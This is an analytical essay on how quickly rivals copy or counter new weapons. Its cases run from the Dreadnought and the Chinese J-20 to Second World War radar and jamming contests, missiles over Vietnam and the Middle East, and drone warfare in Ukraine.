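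Gilli and Gilli chose China because it should have found copying easier than Germany did. Its economy had grown far faster and was more open to foreign technology. In 2007, 2009 and 2011 Chinese hackers took some 50 terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including designs for American stealth fighters. China also obtained an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia in 1999 and recruited engineers who had worked for Western aerospace firms.

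The resulting fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017 and was, in their judgement, clearly inferior to the American F-22. Its sides, its rear and the small extra wings near its nose were too visible to radar, and it lacked an engine that could sustain supersonic flight efficiently. China spent about $22 billion on developing a fighter engine between 2010 and 2015, and one of the new engines exploded in a ground test in 2015. In November 2018 three of the four J-20s that performed at China's main air show had Russian engines.

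Gilli and Gilli compare Germany's three to five years with China's twenty, but they seem to start counting at different points. The German figure fits a count from Dreadnought's entry into service, while the Chinese figure runs from the start of the J-20 programme, several years before the F-22 entered service. The dates they give allow a more even comparison.

| | Germany and HMS Dreadnought | China and the F-22 |
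|---|---|---|
| Follower learns of the idea or starts work | 1903 | Late 1990s |
| Original enters service | 1906 | 2005 |
| Follower's version | About 1909–11 | 2017, still inferior |
| Lag from the original's entry into service | 3–5 years | More than 12 years |
| Lag from the earlier date | 6–8 years | More than 20 years |

Whichever starting date we use, China took at least two to four times as long as Germany had. The difference is smaller than the headline figures suggest, but still large. The J-20 had been in service for less than two years when the article appeared, and it may have improved a good deal since. Even if it had matched the F-22 by 2025, the lag from the F-22's entry into service would still have been twenty years.

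Gilli and Gilli's evidence on cost is weaker. They quote an estimate of $100–120 million for each J-20 against $143 million for an F-22, and describe this as a saving of 14 to 20 percent, but the figures give 16 to 30 percent. These are also prices per aircraft, which partly reflect wages and the size of the production run, whereas Mansfield measured the cost of developing a product and bringing it to market. Gilli and Gilli also cite a 2017 US Air Force study, which estimated that restarting F-22 production six years after it stopped would cost $10 billion. Some of that would presumably have paid for new tooling and for finding suppliers again, so it does not measure lost knowledge alone.

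Their claim about the J-20's electronics is the least certain. Little was public about its radar or how its computers combine data from different sensors, so they inferred weakness there from reported problems with its flight-control software. They had warned in 2018 that the outside of a modern weapon reveals almost nothing about its sensors and software, apart from obvious mistakes in its shape. The case against the aircraft rests mainly on its visible flaws, which are mistakes of that kind, and on its engine problems, which are better documented.

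China also struggled to copy an older aircraft, Russia's Su-27 fighter, even though it had built the plane under licence and Russian experts had trained its workers. In 2004 it broke the agreement and made its own version. At one point the Chinese engines reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with 400 for the Su-27's. In 2016 China bought 24 Su-35s, an upgraded Russian version of the Su-27.

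### Is complexity really the cause?

Gilli and Gilli's article drew objections from several directions. They had criticised the political scientist Michael Horowitz for writing that specific military technologies are not difficult to copy, and for warning that closer ties with commercial industry could make them "lootable". Horowitz and Pasandideh (2019) responded in *Correspondence*, in the same journal as the article, and Gilli and Gilli replied there. Horowitz's earlier remarks and the article differ partly because they concern different kinds of weapon. His warning about technology drawn from the commercial sector applies much better to small drones or computers than to stealth fighters.

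Robert Farley, a scholar of military technology, doubted whether Dreadnought and stealth aircraft are comparable. He argued that Dreadnought mostly rearranged existing technologies, whereas stealth required new research, and that Japan and the United States had arrived at the all-big-gun idea before Britain. In the first part of The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, Gilli and Gilli reply that Dreadnought depended on some very new components, including turbines and long-range fire control. They add that the F-22 also built on earlier work. Its stealth improved on the F-117's, shrinking the radar image from the size of a golf ball to that of a marble, and its engine drew on advances of the 1970s.

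Their reply helps with the comparison, but two cases cannot separate the effect of complexity from everything else that differed between Germany in 1906 and China in 2005. Japan is a useful third case because it tried to copy advanced weapons both early and late in the twentieth century. In 1905 its navy consisted mostly of British-built warships, and by 1912–13 it had commissioned two battleships that were faster and heavier than their British equivalents. In the 1980s and 1990s Japan was far richer and had been building weapons with American help for decades, yet its F-2 fighter was no better than the American F-16C it was based on and cost at least twice as much.

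Farley also suggested, in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), that legal trade and joint production may spread military technology better than cyber-espionage does. Japan and China both had such help with the F-2 and the Chinese version of the Su-27, and still did poorly. These cases count against his suggestion but don't refute it, because nobody knows how much worse the results would have been without the help. Farley's other suggestion, that some weapons fail to spread because governments choose to spend money elsewhere, has more support. During the Cold War, for example, China gave less attention to military aircraft than to missiles or warships.

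Those choices seem to have left China better at missiles. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, testimony from 2014, describes missiles as one of the few areas in which Chinese applied research was good enough to build modern weapons, and adds that manufacturing was no longer an obstacle. This is consistent with Gilli and Gilli's argument, since they expect a country to copy best where it already has experience. But it means that a country can copy one weapon slowly and another quickly in the same year.

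*Guns and butter*, a 2025 study, maps how knowledge passes between civilian and military research. It concludes that the United States is poised to keep a lasting advantage if current trends continue, especially because its defence sector is good at drawing on advanced civilian technology. The study agrees with Gilli and Gilli about who stays ahead, but its explanation is hard to reconcile with their argument that civilian industry has become much less useful for making weapons.

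The most important objection is that a rival may not need a copy at all. Farley pointed out that China's stealth technology was second only to America's. In the second part of their reply in The Diplomat, Gilli and Gilli answer that second place may be worth little when small flaws are enough to make an aircraft visible. They accept that tactics and electronic warfare can partly make up for worse aircraft, but argue that a country that wants to be a regional or global power also needs fighters, carriers and submarines of its own. That is a fair point about China's ambitions, but a rival that only wants to deny the leader a decisive victory can do so without matching the leader's best aircraft. The F-22's long copying lag is therefore only an upper limit on how long the leader's advantage lasts.

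### The cheap end: Russia's Shahed drones

Russia quickly copied the Shahed, an Iranian one-way attack drone. It began firing Iranian-made Shaheds at Ukraine in 2022 and, with Iranian help, set up its own production in the Alabuga industrial zone, east of Moscow. According to Defence24's *Race for the skies*, Russia made about 2,800 of these drones in 2023 and was making 5,800 a month in 2026, about 25 times the 2023 rate. The article's author, Dmytro Zhmailo, works for a Ukrainian security think tank, and outsiders cannot inspect the factory. But he also reports that Russia launched more than 41,500 Shaheds in the first seven months of 2026, or about 5,900 a month, which is close to the production figure.

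Roughly 3,000 of the drones Russia makes each month are jet-powered versions that fly at more than 400 km/h. Russia followed Gerschenkron's pattern for latecomers by starting from Iran's working design and concentrating on making the drones faster and in larger numbers. This reversed the usual direction of copying, because Russia has far more experience than Iran in designing military aircraft. A country that leads in most weapons can still be the follower in one, and its experience then helps it copy faster.

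Iran's own experience with a more advanced drone was very different. After an American RQ-170, a stealthy reconnaissance drone, crashed in Iran, the government claimed to have reverse-engineered it. In 2018, Gilli and Gilli found no evidence that Iran had copied more than the frame, and the model it displayed had no landing gear. They also expected military drones to become about as complex as manned aircraft. That may hold for drones like the RQ-170, but Russia has fired tens of thousands of drones that are far less complex.

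### Which weapons are slow to copy?

The number of parts in a weapon is a poor guide on its own to how hard it is to copy, because the Soviet Union flew a copy of the B-29 within two years of Stalin's order. The usefulness of an imperfect copy probably matters more. Gilli and Gilli cite an estimate that the last 10 percent of performance takes 40 percent of total spending on most projects. If that is right, a follower content with 90 percent of the performance saves two-fifths of the cost. Russia can accept this with a drone launched by the thousand, since each failure loses only one drone. Small flaws matter more on a stealth aircraft, where three screw heads standing less than an eighth of an inch above the surface are enough to make it more visible to radar.

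Copying a weapon also depends on the follower's existing industry. Germany could use Krupp's steel for battleships, but the Soviet Union had no machine that could cut an American propeller.

Copying is also easier when a sample or a set of drawings contains most of what the follower needs to know. A captured Sidewinder contained much of that knowledge, but the data that China took from the Pentagon did not show how to make a reliable engine. A thief can copy software perfectly, but the F-22's flight software would be little use in a J-20, which has a different shape, engines and sensors. Stolen software is more useful if it runs on ordinary computers.

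By these tests, a rival should be able to copy a cheap attack drone in a year or two, while a quiet submarine or a stealth fighter might take it decades. But weapons that are hard to copy also tend to be slow to build, which slows the leader too. The F-22 entered service about twenty years after the project began, and the United States stopped making it six years later, after buying fewer than 200.

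## How fast did countermeasures follow in the radar contests of 1940 to 1982?

A rival that cannot copy a weapon may still be able to reduce its effect, and the time this takes, the countermeasure lag, then determines how long the leader stays ahead. Between 1940 and 1982, air forces used radio and radar to guide bombers, fighters and missiles, and their enemies repeatedly found ways to interfere. These contests are good for measuring the lag because historians can date many of the new systems and the countermeasures to them to the month, and some to the day.

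A radar sends out a short pulse of radio waves and listens for the echo. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so an echo that returns after 667 millionths comes from an aircraft 100 kilometres away. The direction of the aerial gives the bearing. An enemy can hide the echo by jamming, which means transmitting noise on the radar's own frequency. The radar's signal weakens on the way out and again on the way back, so the echo fades with the fourth power of the distance. The jammer's signal travels one way only and fades with the square. At twice the distance the echo is 16 times weaker and the noise only four times weaker, so a small jammer can hide a distant aircraft, though the radar may see through the noise as the aircraft gets close. An enemy can also create false echoes by dropping metal strips half as long as the radar's wavelength, which reflect it strongly. Both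 tricks depend on knowing the frequency, so the radar's owner can escape them by moving to another one until the enemy finds that too. (Stealth aircraft work differently, by returning a weak echo in the first place.)

### The bombing beams of 1940 and 1941

The German air force bombed Britain mostly at night from the autumn of 1940, and its crews had to find their targets in a blacked-out country. It first guided them with Knickebein ("crooked leg"), a pair of radio beams. One aerial transmitted Morse dots slightly to one side of the route and dashes slightly to the other. Where the two overlapped, the pilot heard a steady tone and knew he was on course. A second beam crossed the first over the target to signal when to drop the bombs.

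The Germans had disguised the receiver as an ordinary bad-weather landing aid, but British engineers who examined one in a shot-down bomber noticed that it was far more sensitive than landing required. On 5 June 1940, according to *Beams from Germany*, a short history by the US National Security Agency, British listeners picked up a German message that mentioned "knickebein" and the town of Kleve. Frederick Lindemann, the government's leading scientific adviser, doubted that such beams could follow the curve of the Earth as far as Britain. On 21 June an aircraft carrying an amateur radio receiver from a London shop searched for the beams and found two, which crossed over the Rolls-Royce works at Derby, then the only factory making the engine of the Spitfire and Hurricane fighters.

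The British first jammed the beams with noise from modified hospital equipment. Later they transmitted extra dots in time with the German ones, so that crews heard the steady tone in the wrong places. The Germans switched on the beams long before the bombers arrived, which gave British aircraft time to find them. The jammers were ready by the time the heavy night raids began in September, about three months after the intercepted message. Knickebein's window of advantage was therefore close to zero or negative.

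Germany's next system, X-Gerät, did give it a temporary advantage. It used about twice the frequency of its predecessor, and its main beam was only about 100 yards wide at 200 miles. Three more beams crossed the main one before the target. At the second, 10 kilometres before the release point, a clock in the aircraft started. At the third, 5 kilometres further on, one hand stopped and another began to run back to zero. If the bomber kept a constant speed, the hand reached zero at the release point and the bombs dropped automatically.

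Germany began using X-Gerät over Britain in August 1940. The British built jammers, but they had mismeasured the German tone and set theirs to 1,500 cycles a second instead of 2,000. They expected a small error not to matter, because an operator in a noisy aircraft would struggle to tell the two tones apart, but a filter in the German equipment responded only to 2,000. The British discovered the mistake after examining a waterlogged set from a bomber that crashed on the Dorset coast on 6 November. They had not corrected the jammers by 14 November, when German bombers destroyed much of the centre of Coventry, but the corrected jammers disrupted a raid on Birmingham on the 19th. The lag was about three months from first use and 13 days from the crash.

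Later the British transmitted a false third beam only one kilometre after the second, so the clock ran back too soon and released the bombs about eight kilometres short of the target.

The British had an answer to the third system, Y-Gerät, almost as soon as it came into service. Decoded messages had mentioned a device named Wotan. R. V. Jones, who ran scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, learned from an expert on German literature that Wotan was a one-eyed god, and guessed that the device used a single beam and measured distance. He was right, but his reasoning was wrong, since the Germans also called X-Gerät Wotan. The system measured distance by sending a signal to the bomber, which sent it back, and timing the reply. By chance it used the frequency of the BBC's idle television transmitter in London. Jones had the transmitter repeat the bombers' replies, faintly at first so that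 the Germans would blame their own equipment, and then louder every few nights. When the Germans realised what had happened, they lost faith in radio navigation over Britain.

These successes reduced the damage from the bombing but did not stop it. In a despatch printed in The Gazette, the British government's official journal, a wartime air-defence commander wrote that radio countermeasures had done as much as any other defence until night fighters became effective in March 1941. But the other defences were weak until then. The raids ended in May 1941 because Germany moved its bombers east to attack the Soviet Union.

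Even X-Gerät's three-month window gave the Germans less of an advantage than its length suggests. They had enough sets for only one unit, which dropped flares for the other bombers to aim at, and they were still short of equipment when the British found a countermeasure.

### Why both sides held back Window

By 1942 British bombers were attacking Germany, which was using radar to defend itself. Josef Kammhuber, who commanded the German night fighters, had divided the approaches into boxes about 20 miles wide. In each box one radar followed a bomber, another followed a German fighter, and a ground controller guided the fighter to within sight of the bomber. In February 1942 the fighters also began to carry their own radar, Lichtenstein. British losses on night raids rose from 2.5 percent of aircraft to about 5 percent that summer. The British air force thought that a loss rate of 5 percent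 over three months made a bomber force unacceptably ineffective, and that 7 percent would make it useless.

O'Dell's *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute*, a study by a serving RAF officer, reports that the British had already known for several years that falling metal strips, codenamed Window, would fill a radar screen with false echoes. They did not use the strips because the first raid would reveal the secret to the Germans, who might then blind British radar. German scientists had discovered the same effect, and the German air force held back for the same reason.

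An enemy copy of Window would have harmed Britain as well as ending its advantage, because Britain also relied on radar. The formula for the window of advantage does not include this harm. Window would also have been very easy to copy, since an enemy could learn everything it needed from one strip of foil and any factory could cut more. A leader might therefore hold back a weapon because it is simple enough to copy easily.

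Both sides had the same fear, but the British used the delay to modify their own radars to limit the effect of Window. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, was so alarmed by German trials in 1942 that he forbade further experiments, including work on a defence, in case the secret leaked. In May 1943 a German crew defected to Scotland with a Lichtenstein set, which British scientists used to confirm that strips about 27 centimetres long would work against both the fighters' radar and the main ground radar. Winston Churchill, the prime minister, authorised Window's use from July.

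The Germans copied the strips, as the British had feared, but did little harm with them. German bombers dropped them over England from October 1943, when Germany had few bombers left to send. The British had delayed using the strips while their own losses ran at around 4 or 5 percent, so in hindsight they probably waited too long. But they could not have been sure of that in 1942, when the German bomber force was stronger.

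### Hamburg and the German recovery

Shortly after midnight on 25 July 1943, some 746 British bombers on their way to Hamburg began to drop 92 million radar-reflecting strips. German operators saw echoes that might have come from 11,000 aircraft. Radar-guided searchlights moved at random, and controllers told their pilots that they could not direct them. The British lost about 11 aircraft, or 1.5 percent of the force. At the 7.2 percent loss rate of a raid on the same city in similar weather a year earlier, they would have lost about 54.

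British bombers returned to Hamburg on three nights over the next ten days, and American bombers attacked by day. The attacks on the city killed as many as 41,000 people. British losses on the three later night raids were 2.2, 3.6 and 4.1 percent. O'Dell takes the rise as a sign that the Germans were recovering faster than the British expected. German recovery explains some of the rise, but the last raid also flew into a violent thunderstorm, which itself brought down aircraft.

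The Germans first recovered by changing tactics. Single-seat day fighters attacked bombers over the target by the light of fires and searchlights, a method German pilots had tried earlier in July. It worked on clear summer nights, but the Germans lost too many of the fighters, which had no equipment for landing blind.

The Germans' lasting method was Zahme Sau, or "Tame Boar". Window hid individual bombers, but the moving cloud of false echoes showed where the whole force was. Controllers therefore stopped guiding one fighter to one bomber and instead broadcast a running commentary on the cloud. The fighters flew into the cloud and searched for bombers themselves. They first did this in strength just over three weeks after Hamburg, on the night of 17 August, when the British attacked the rocket research station at Peenemünde and lost about 7 percent of their aircraft. The British had chosen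 a moonlit night so that their crews could see the target, but the moonlight also helped the German pilots.

The new method depended on a broadcast, which the British set out to disrupt. By late August their radio operators were transmitting engine noise on the controllers' frequency. From October special bombers carried German speakers, who listened for the commentary and jammed it. The Germans then directed fighters through the music played on a forces radio station, with waltzes for Munich and jazz for Berlin, and the British jammed that too.

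The Germans took longer to change their equipment than their tactics. Their new fighter radar, SN-2, used a wavelength of more than three metres, and strips cut for the older sets hardly reflected it. Most night fighters had SN-2 by early 1944, about six months after Hamburg. British losses over Germany averaged 4.1 percent in November 1943, 4.4 percent in December and 6.3 percent in January.

The worst night came on 30 March 1944, when the Germans shot down 95 of 795 bombers on the way to and from Nuremberg. SN-2 was only part of the reason. The night was clear, the bombers left condensation trails, and a diversion over the North Sea failed to draw the fighters away.

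Between November 1943 and March 1944 the British lost 1,047 bombers. They could absorb these losses because they had nearly doubled their available crews, from 515 in January 1943 to 974 in March 1944, while German night fighter crews had increased by only 67, to 376. The German countermeasure worked, but its advantage was too small to stop the British, who were replacing their losses faster.

### Radars that gave away the bombers

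British equipment also helped the Germans recover. From 30 January 1943 British bombers carried H2S, a radar that drew a rough map of the ground below. It needed no signal from Britain, so the Germans could not defeat it by jamming a distant transmitter. But it depended on the cavity magnetron, which generated very short waves at high power and which German industry did not have.

On 2 February, three days after the radar's first use on a raid, a bomber carrying it crashed near Rotterdam. Göring said he had expected the British to be ahead but had hoped that Germany could at least "be in the same race". The electronics company Telefunken rebuilt the set and made replicas.

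The Germans then both copied and countered H2S, which makes the two lags unusually easy to compare. Naxos, a receiver that only detected H2S transmissions, went into night fighters from November 1943, about nine months after the crash. Berlin, the first German night fighter radar with a magnetron, entered service in April 1945, about 26 months after the crash, and only about 25 sets saw use. The countermeasure took roughly a third as long as the copy and arrived early enough to be useful.

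Naxos could pick up H2S from as far as 60 miles away because it detected the radar's pulse on its outward journey, when it was much stronger than the echo. British crews made detection easier by leaving their sets on for the whole flight. On at least one occasion German ground stations were following the bombers when they were only 40 miles from the British coast. General Josef Schmid, who replaced Kammhuber, later called H2S the most reliable way of plotting a raid.

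The bombers also carried Monica, a small radar in the tail that warned of fighters behind. The Germans captured one within about a week of its first use and developed Flensburg, a receiver that detected its signals. By early 1944 their fighters were using Flensburg to home in on the bombers.

### What a captured set was worth

The British learned this on 13 July 1944, when an inexperienced German crew lost its way and landed in Suffolk. The aircraft carried SN-2 and Flensburg, and British intelligence had known about neither. Scientists measured the frequency of SN-2 and found that they already had strips long enough to affect it. Bombers had dropped these strips in June to simulate an invasion fleet approaching the wrong part of the French coast. Within days the British were using them against German fighters. Tests also showed that Flensburg could detect Monica from up to 130 miles, and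 Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, had every Monica set removed.

The British countered SN-2 within a few days of learning about it, but by then it had been working for at least six months. The longer period was what mattered to the crews over Nuremberg, because the British were suffering from a weapon they did not know existed. Secrecy gave the Germans more time than the technical difficulty of a countermeasure did, since the strips needed to counter SN-2 were already in British warehouses for at least part of those months.

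Oboe was a British system for guiding bombers along radio signals from England. It entered service in December 1942, and German efforts to jam it had little success for a year. In January 1944 the Germans shot down an aircraft carrying the equipment, and within a week they were jamming the signals. The share of bombs that hit their targets fell from 90 percent to less than 25 percent. The British had long expected this and immediately changed to new wavelengths. They kept the old signal on the air as a decoy, and the Germans went on jamming it for more than six months.

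From August 1944 to January 1945, British losses on the main night raids were only 1.3 percent. O'Dell argues that electronic warfare was the most important reason. By then Germany had also lost its early-warning stations in France and Belgium, and it lacked the fuel to train new pilots properly. To separate these causes, he uses trials from June 1945, after the surrender, in which British bombers flew mock raids against German radar stations in Denmark. The Allied armies had bypassed these stations, and their German crews still operated them. The crews never distinguished a decoy raid from a real one.

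The trials are good evidence that jamming could confuse the ground controllers. They took place in daylight and without night fighters, so they are weaker evidence of how many bombers the Germans would have shot down. O'Dell's other evidence is that losses rose again whenever jamming could not help. On 16 March 1945, in excellent visibility, German fighters destroyed 8.7 percent of 277 bombers over Nuremberg. This suggests that fuel was not the only problem, although clear skies always favour fighters.

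### Guided missiles over Vietnam

After the war the Soviet Union developed radar-guided anti-aircraft missiles. The first to see wide use, which NATO called the SA-2, relied on a radar at the launch site to track both the target and the missile, while a computer sent steering commands by radio. The missile was no secret, since one had brought down an American U-2 spy plane over the Soviet Union in May 1960. Yet when North Vietnam shot down an American fighter with an SA-2 on 24 July 1965, the American fighters flying over the country had no jammers against it.

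The Americans attacked the radars first, using two-seat fighters known as Wild Weasels, which carried receivers that detected a missile site's transmissions. They destroyed their first site in December 1965, five months after the first loss. Destroying the radar blinded the rest of the site, according to From Balloons to Drones' *Your grandfather was a spy!* The North Vietnamese learned to switch on their radars for only a few seconds at a time. This protected the sites but gave their crews less time to guide a missile, so the Wild Weasels reduced the threat even when they hit nothing.

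The second American answer was a jamming pod carried under a fighter's wing, which reached the squadrons in the autumn of 1966, about 15 months after the first loss. Four aircraft flew in a fixed formation so that their noise overlapped, and the radar operators could see roughly where the group was but not the individual aircraft. By American counts, about one missile in 18 brought down an aircraft in 1965, and fewer than one in 100 did so in 1968. Part of this drop came from pilots learning to dodge missiles they saw in time. The record is also incomplete. According to the foreword to Nalty's official history, *Tactics and Techniques of Electronic Warfare*, much of the key material was still too closely held to publish easily.

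Fifteen months was a long lag, since the Americans had known about the weapon for five years. Their heavy bombers had carried jammers for most of that time, but their fighters had not, because the air force had not expected to fly them regularly through missile defences. As with the British warnings of chlorine in 1915, knowing about the weapon had not been enough to start work on a countermeasure for the fighters.

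The missile also made anti-aircraft guns more effective, because pilots flew low to avoid it and came within the guns' range. Guns brought down more American aircraft over North Vietnam than missiles did. The jamming pods were valuable in large part because they let pilots fly high again.

In December 1972 the United States sent B-52 heavy bombers to attack Hanoi and lost 15 in 11 nights. The bombers carried powerful jammers, but at first they all flew in along much the same route and at similar heights, and their turn after bombing pointed the jamming aerials away from the missile radars. The North Vietnamese shot down nine in the first three nights. The Americans then sent the bombers in from several directions at once and varied their heights. They lost no B-52s on the last two nights, when the defenders were also running short of missiles. The bombers had carried the countermeasure from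 the start, but predictable flying had made it much less effective.

### The Middle East in 1973 and 1982

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel under cover of a newer Soviet missile, the SA-6. It homed in on radar waves that a ground station bounced off the target, and it used frequencies that Israel's American-made jammers did not cover. Its launchers also moved on tracked vehicles, so a site that Israeli aircraft photographed in the morning could be empty by the afternoon. Israel lost about 100 aircraft to missiles and guns in less than three weeks, around a quarter of its combat strength.

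The quickest Israeli response came from the army. In mid-October 1973, about ten days after the war began, Israeli troops crossed the Suez Canal and overran missile batteries on the Egyptian side, which opened a gap for Israeli aircraft. The attack required no knowledge of the missile's electronics.

Israel's air force took much longer to show that it could beat the missiles by itself. In 1981 Syria moved SA-6 batteries into the Bekaa Valley in eastern Lebanon, and Israel watched them for more than a year with small unmanned aircraft. On 9 June 1982 it sent in decoys, and the Syrian crews switched on their radars to track them. Israeli missiles homed in on the radar signals, and aircraft bombed the launchers. By the usual count Israel destroyed 17 of 19 batteries that afternoon and lost no aircraft to them. When Syrian fighters took off to defend the sites, Israeli jammers cut them off from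 their ground controllers. Syria lost more than 80 aircraft within a few days.

Eight years and eight months passed between October 1973 and June 1982, but this overstates the countermeasure lag, because Israel probably had a workable method some years earlier and no large war in which to use it. The date when a countermeasure becomes good enough cannot be established in peacetime, so the figure is only an upper limit.

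### The record of moves and answers

| Move | Answer | Lag from first use | Lag from the clue or capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knickebein beams, 1940 | Noise and false dots, by September 1940 | None; ready before the main night raids | About 3 months |
| X-Gerät beams, August 1940 | Corrected jammers, November 1940 | 3 months | 13 days |
| Y-Gerät beam, winter 1940–41 | BBC transmitter | Close to none | Prepared in advance |
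| Oboe, December 1942 | Jamming, January 1944 | 13 months | Less than a week |
| H2S, January 1943 | Naxos in night fighters, November 1943 | 9–10 months | 9 months |
| Window, July 1943 | Tame Boar, August 1943 | Just over 3 weeks | Same |
| Window, July 1943 | SN-2 in most fighters, early 1944 | About 6 months | Same |
| SN-2, in most fighters by early 1944 | Longer strips, July 1944 | About 6 months | Days |
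| SA-2 over North Vietnam, July 1965 | Wild Weasels, December 1965 | 5 months | More than 5 years from the U-2 |
| SA-2 over North Vietnam, July 1965 | Jamming pods, autumn 1966 | About 15 months | More than 6 years from the U-2 |
| SA-6, October 1973 | Ground attack on the batteries | About 10 days | Same |
| SA-6, October 1973 | Decoys and anti-radar missiles, June 1982 | At most 8 years 8 months | Same |

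Every Second World War device in the table was countered within 13 months. When the rival already had suitable jammers or strips, capturing a sample could cut the remaining wait to days. The wait was nine months when the rival had to develop a new receiver for wavelengths it had never used, as with Naxos.

### Does success provoke the countermeasure?

The American strategist Luttwak offers a general explanation for this pattern in *Strategy*. He argues that in most of life a method that works will go on working, but in war the enemy reacts "to undo everything being attempted" and puts most effort into undoing whatever hurts most. *The Logic of War and Peace*, a review by the Australian air force engineer Hood (2020), applies the argument to technology. A new device gives only a brief advantage because the enemy counters it, while less remarkable equipment keeps its modest usefulness for longer.

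The radar contests support much of this. Hamburg is the clearest case, since the success of Window forced the Germans to abandon a rigid system that some of their own officers already doubted, and its replacement was soon destroying more bombers than before. Reason's *The Paradoxes of War*, another review of the book, describes a logic that turns strength into weakness. H2S and Monica fit that description almost literally, because crews found them useful enough to leave running, which let the Germans track the bombers.

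The evidence also supports the claim about modest equipment. Jammers could not affect a pilot's eyesight, and German fighters did best on clear nights even in 1945. Over North Vietnam, gunners aiming by eye kept shooting down aircraft after jamming pods had made the missiles less effective.

But a device's success is a poor predictor of when the countermeasure will come. The British countered Y-Gerät before it had achieved anything, because they had intelligence about it. Oboe was one of the most successful devices of the war and lasted longer than any of the others. The Germans tried to stop it but could not until they had a set to examine. In most of these cases the rival was trying but lacked information or equipment on the right wavelength.

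The table is also biased in Luttwak's favour, since historians tend to write about devices that were countered. O'Dell mentions several that the Germans did not defeat before the war ended. An improved H2S, for example, made their decoy sites nearly useless, because fooling it took 500 reflectors in every square mile, each set at an angle accurate to a third of a degree. Luttwak himself allows for some exceptions. Warbird Forum's *The paradoxical logic of strategy* quotes him as writing that a course of action will tend to turn into its opposite unless some outside change outweighs the logic of strategy. The Allied advance through France was such a change. With that qualification, though, almost any outcome fits the theory, and it doesn't predict when a reversal will happen.

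His practical advice is easier to test. He recommends that armed forces develop "diverse second-best equipment" alongside the best, so that one countermeasure cannot defeat everything. The British did this with Oboe, whose replacement wavelengths were ready before the Germans jammed the original. Göring, however, stopped work on a defence against Window, and for several weeks in 1943 the German ground radars, searchlights and fighters failed together.

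A brief advantage can still help a leader greatly if it is ready to act. In July 1943 the British already had the bombers and needed only to load them with foil, so Window took almost no time to field. They used the three weeks before Tame Boar to burn much of Hamburg, but Germany fought on for almost two more years. In 1982 Israel had its decoys, missiles and aircraft in place before the first Syrian radar came on, and it needed only one afternoon without a Syrian countermeasure.

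## How fast do copies and countermeasures appear in the Ukraine war?

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 set off contests much like those over radar, but with far cheaper weapons. Both armies now fight largely with small drones, and each tries to jam, shoot down or copy the other's. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army's research centre, cites estimates that drones cause about 80 percent of battlefield casualties and 60 to 70 percent of Russia's equipment losses. Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022 and 4.5 million in 2025.

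Molloy interviewed 38 people, including Ukrainian soldiers with experience of drone operations, engineers from Ukrainian companies, and Australian officials and experts. The interviews are good for finding out what changed, in roughly what order, and why people on the Ukrainian side think it changed. They cannot give an average lag before a copy or countermeasure appears, because interviewees described what they remembered rather than working through a fixed list of weapons. No Russians took part, and outsiders cannot check the interviewees' claims because they are anonymous. Many of the study's numbers come from press reports and official statements, and Molloy warns against reading the findings as universal or definitive.

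### Radio-controlled drones against jammers

The most common attack drone is the FPV (first-person view) drone, a small quadcopter whose pilot wears goggles that show the view from its camera. One radio signal carries the pilot's commands to the drone, and another carries the video back. A jammer near the target drowns out the commands with radio noise as the drone gets close.

Both the commands and the noise travel one way, so both fade with the square of the distance, and roughly speaking the stronger signal at the drone wins. If the jammer has to spread its power over *N* channels, it drowns out the pilot within a distance of

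d = D × √(P_j / (N × P_o))

where D is the distance from the pilot to the drone, P_j is the jammer's power and P_o is the power of the pilot's transmitter. Suppose that the pilot is 10 kilometres away and the jammer is ten times as powerful as the transmitter. If the jammer knows the channel, it can cut the link about 30 kilometres away. If it has to cover 100 channels, its reach falls to about 3 kilometres, and with 1,000 channels it falls to 1 kilometre. (These numbers are illustrative, and hills, buildings and aerials change them a great deal.)

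Drone operators therefore had a strong reason to use more frequencies. In 2023 most FPV drones received commands on two bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz. Molloy reports that between 2024 and 2025 the range widened to between 300–400 and 1,200 megahertz. Armies needed many more jammers to cover it, and they still do not have enough to protect the whole front.

Early drones sent analogue video on one main frequency, so anyone with a portable receiver could watch the flight and see the pilot's target. Newer digital links can hop between frequencies in a sequence known only to the drone and its pilot. Some drones also carry SIM cards for Ukrainian mobile networks, so the pilot can control them over the internet. One interviewee said that his side often sends a drone to find and destroy the jamming station before sending the others.

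Estimates of how long these exchanges take mostly fall between two weeks and three months. That range comes from Samuel Bendett, an American analyst of Russian drones who surveyed the war in the summer of 2025, according to CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington. The war correspondent David Kirichenko said the cycle typically takes a few months and occasionally a few weeks. Soldiers give shorter figures. One of Molloy's interviewees said changes come weekly, and an officer in a Ukrainian anti-aircraft unit told a reporter he had to adapt every month or faster.

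All of these are judgements, and they probably describe different things. A crew can change frequency or update software within days, but replacing the cameras on a large share of a drone fleet takes longer. In October 2025, Russia began sending armoured vehicles forward under thick fog, which blinded the daylight cameras on most Ukrainian drones. In early November its vehicles broke into the defences around the city of Pokrovsk. Ukraine responded by fitting heat-detecting thermal cameras to many more drones. Russia's gains peaked at about 70 square kilometres a day at the start of December and fell to about 10 by the end of the month. That is a lag of roughly two months, although the cameras may not explain the whole fall.

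Jamming had a more lasting effect on weapons that their users could not modify. The American Excalibur artillery shell steers by GPS, whose signals are so faint when they reach the ground that a modest transmitter can drown them out. Ukraine began firing these shells in 2022, and within about a year Russian jamming had made them much less accurate. Gun crews have to wait for the manufacturer to change the shell, while a drone crew that loses its link can try another frequency the next day. The exact loss of accuracy is uncertain, because the usual figures trace back to unpublished Ukrainian assessments.

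### Fibre-optic drones

A drone controlled through a cable cannot be jammed. As it flies, it unrolls a glass fibre thinner than fishing line, which carries the commands and the video. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as "Flash", first documented a Russian drone of this kind on 7 March 2024. Ukrainians had reproduced it a week later, according to Molloy.

One of Molloy's interviewees said that his company had built a fibre-optic drone in 2022, but that the spool was the problem because 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. At that price, 10 kilometres would have cost $20,000, a lot for a drone that makes one flight. The technique became practical when both sides could buy cheap spools from China.

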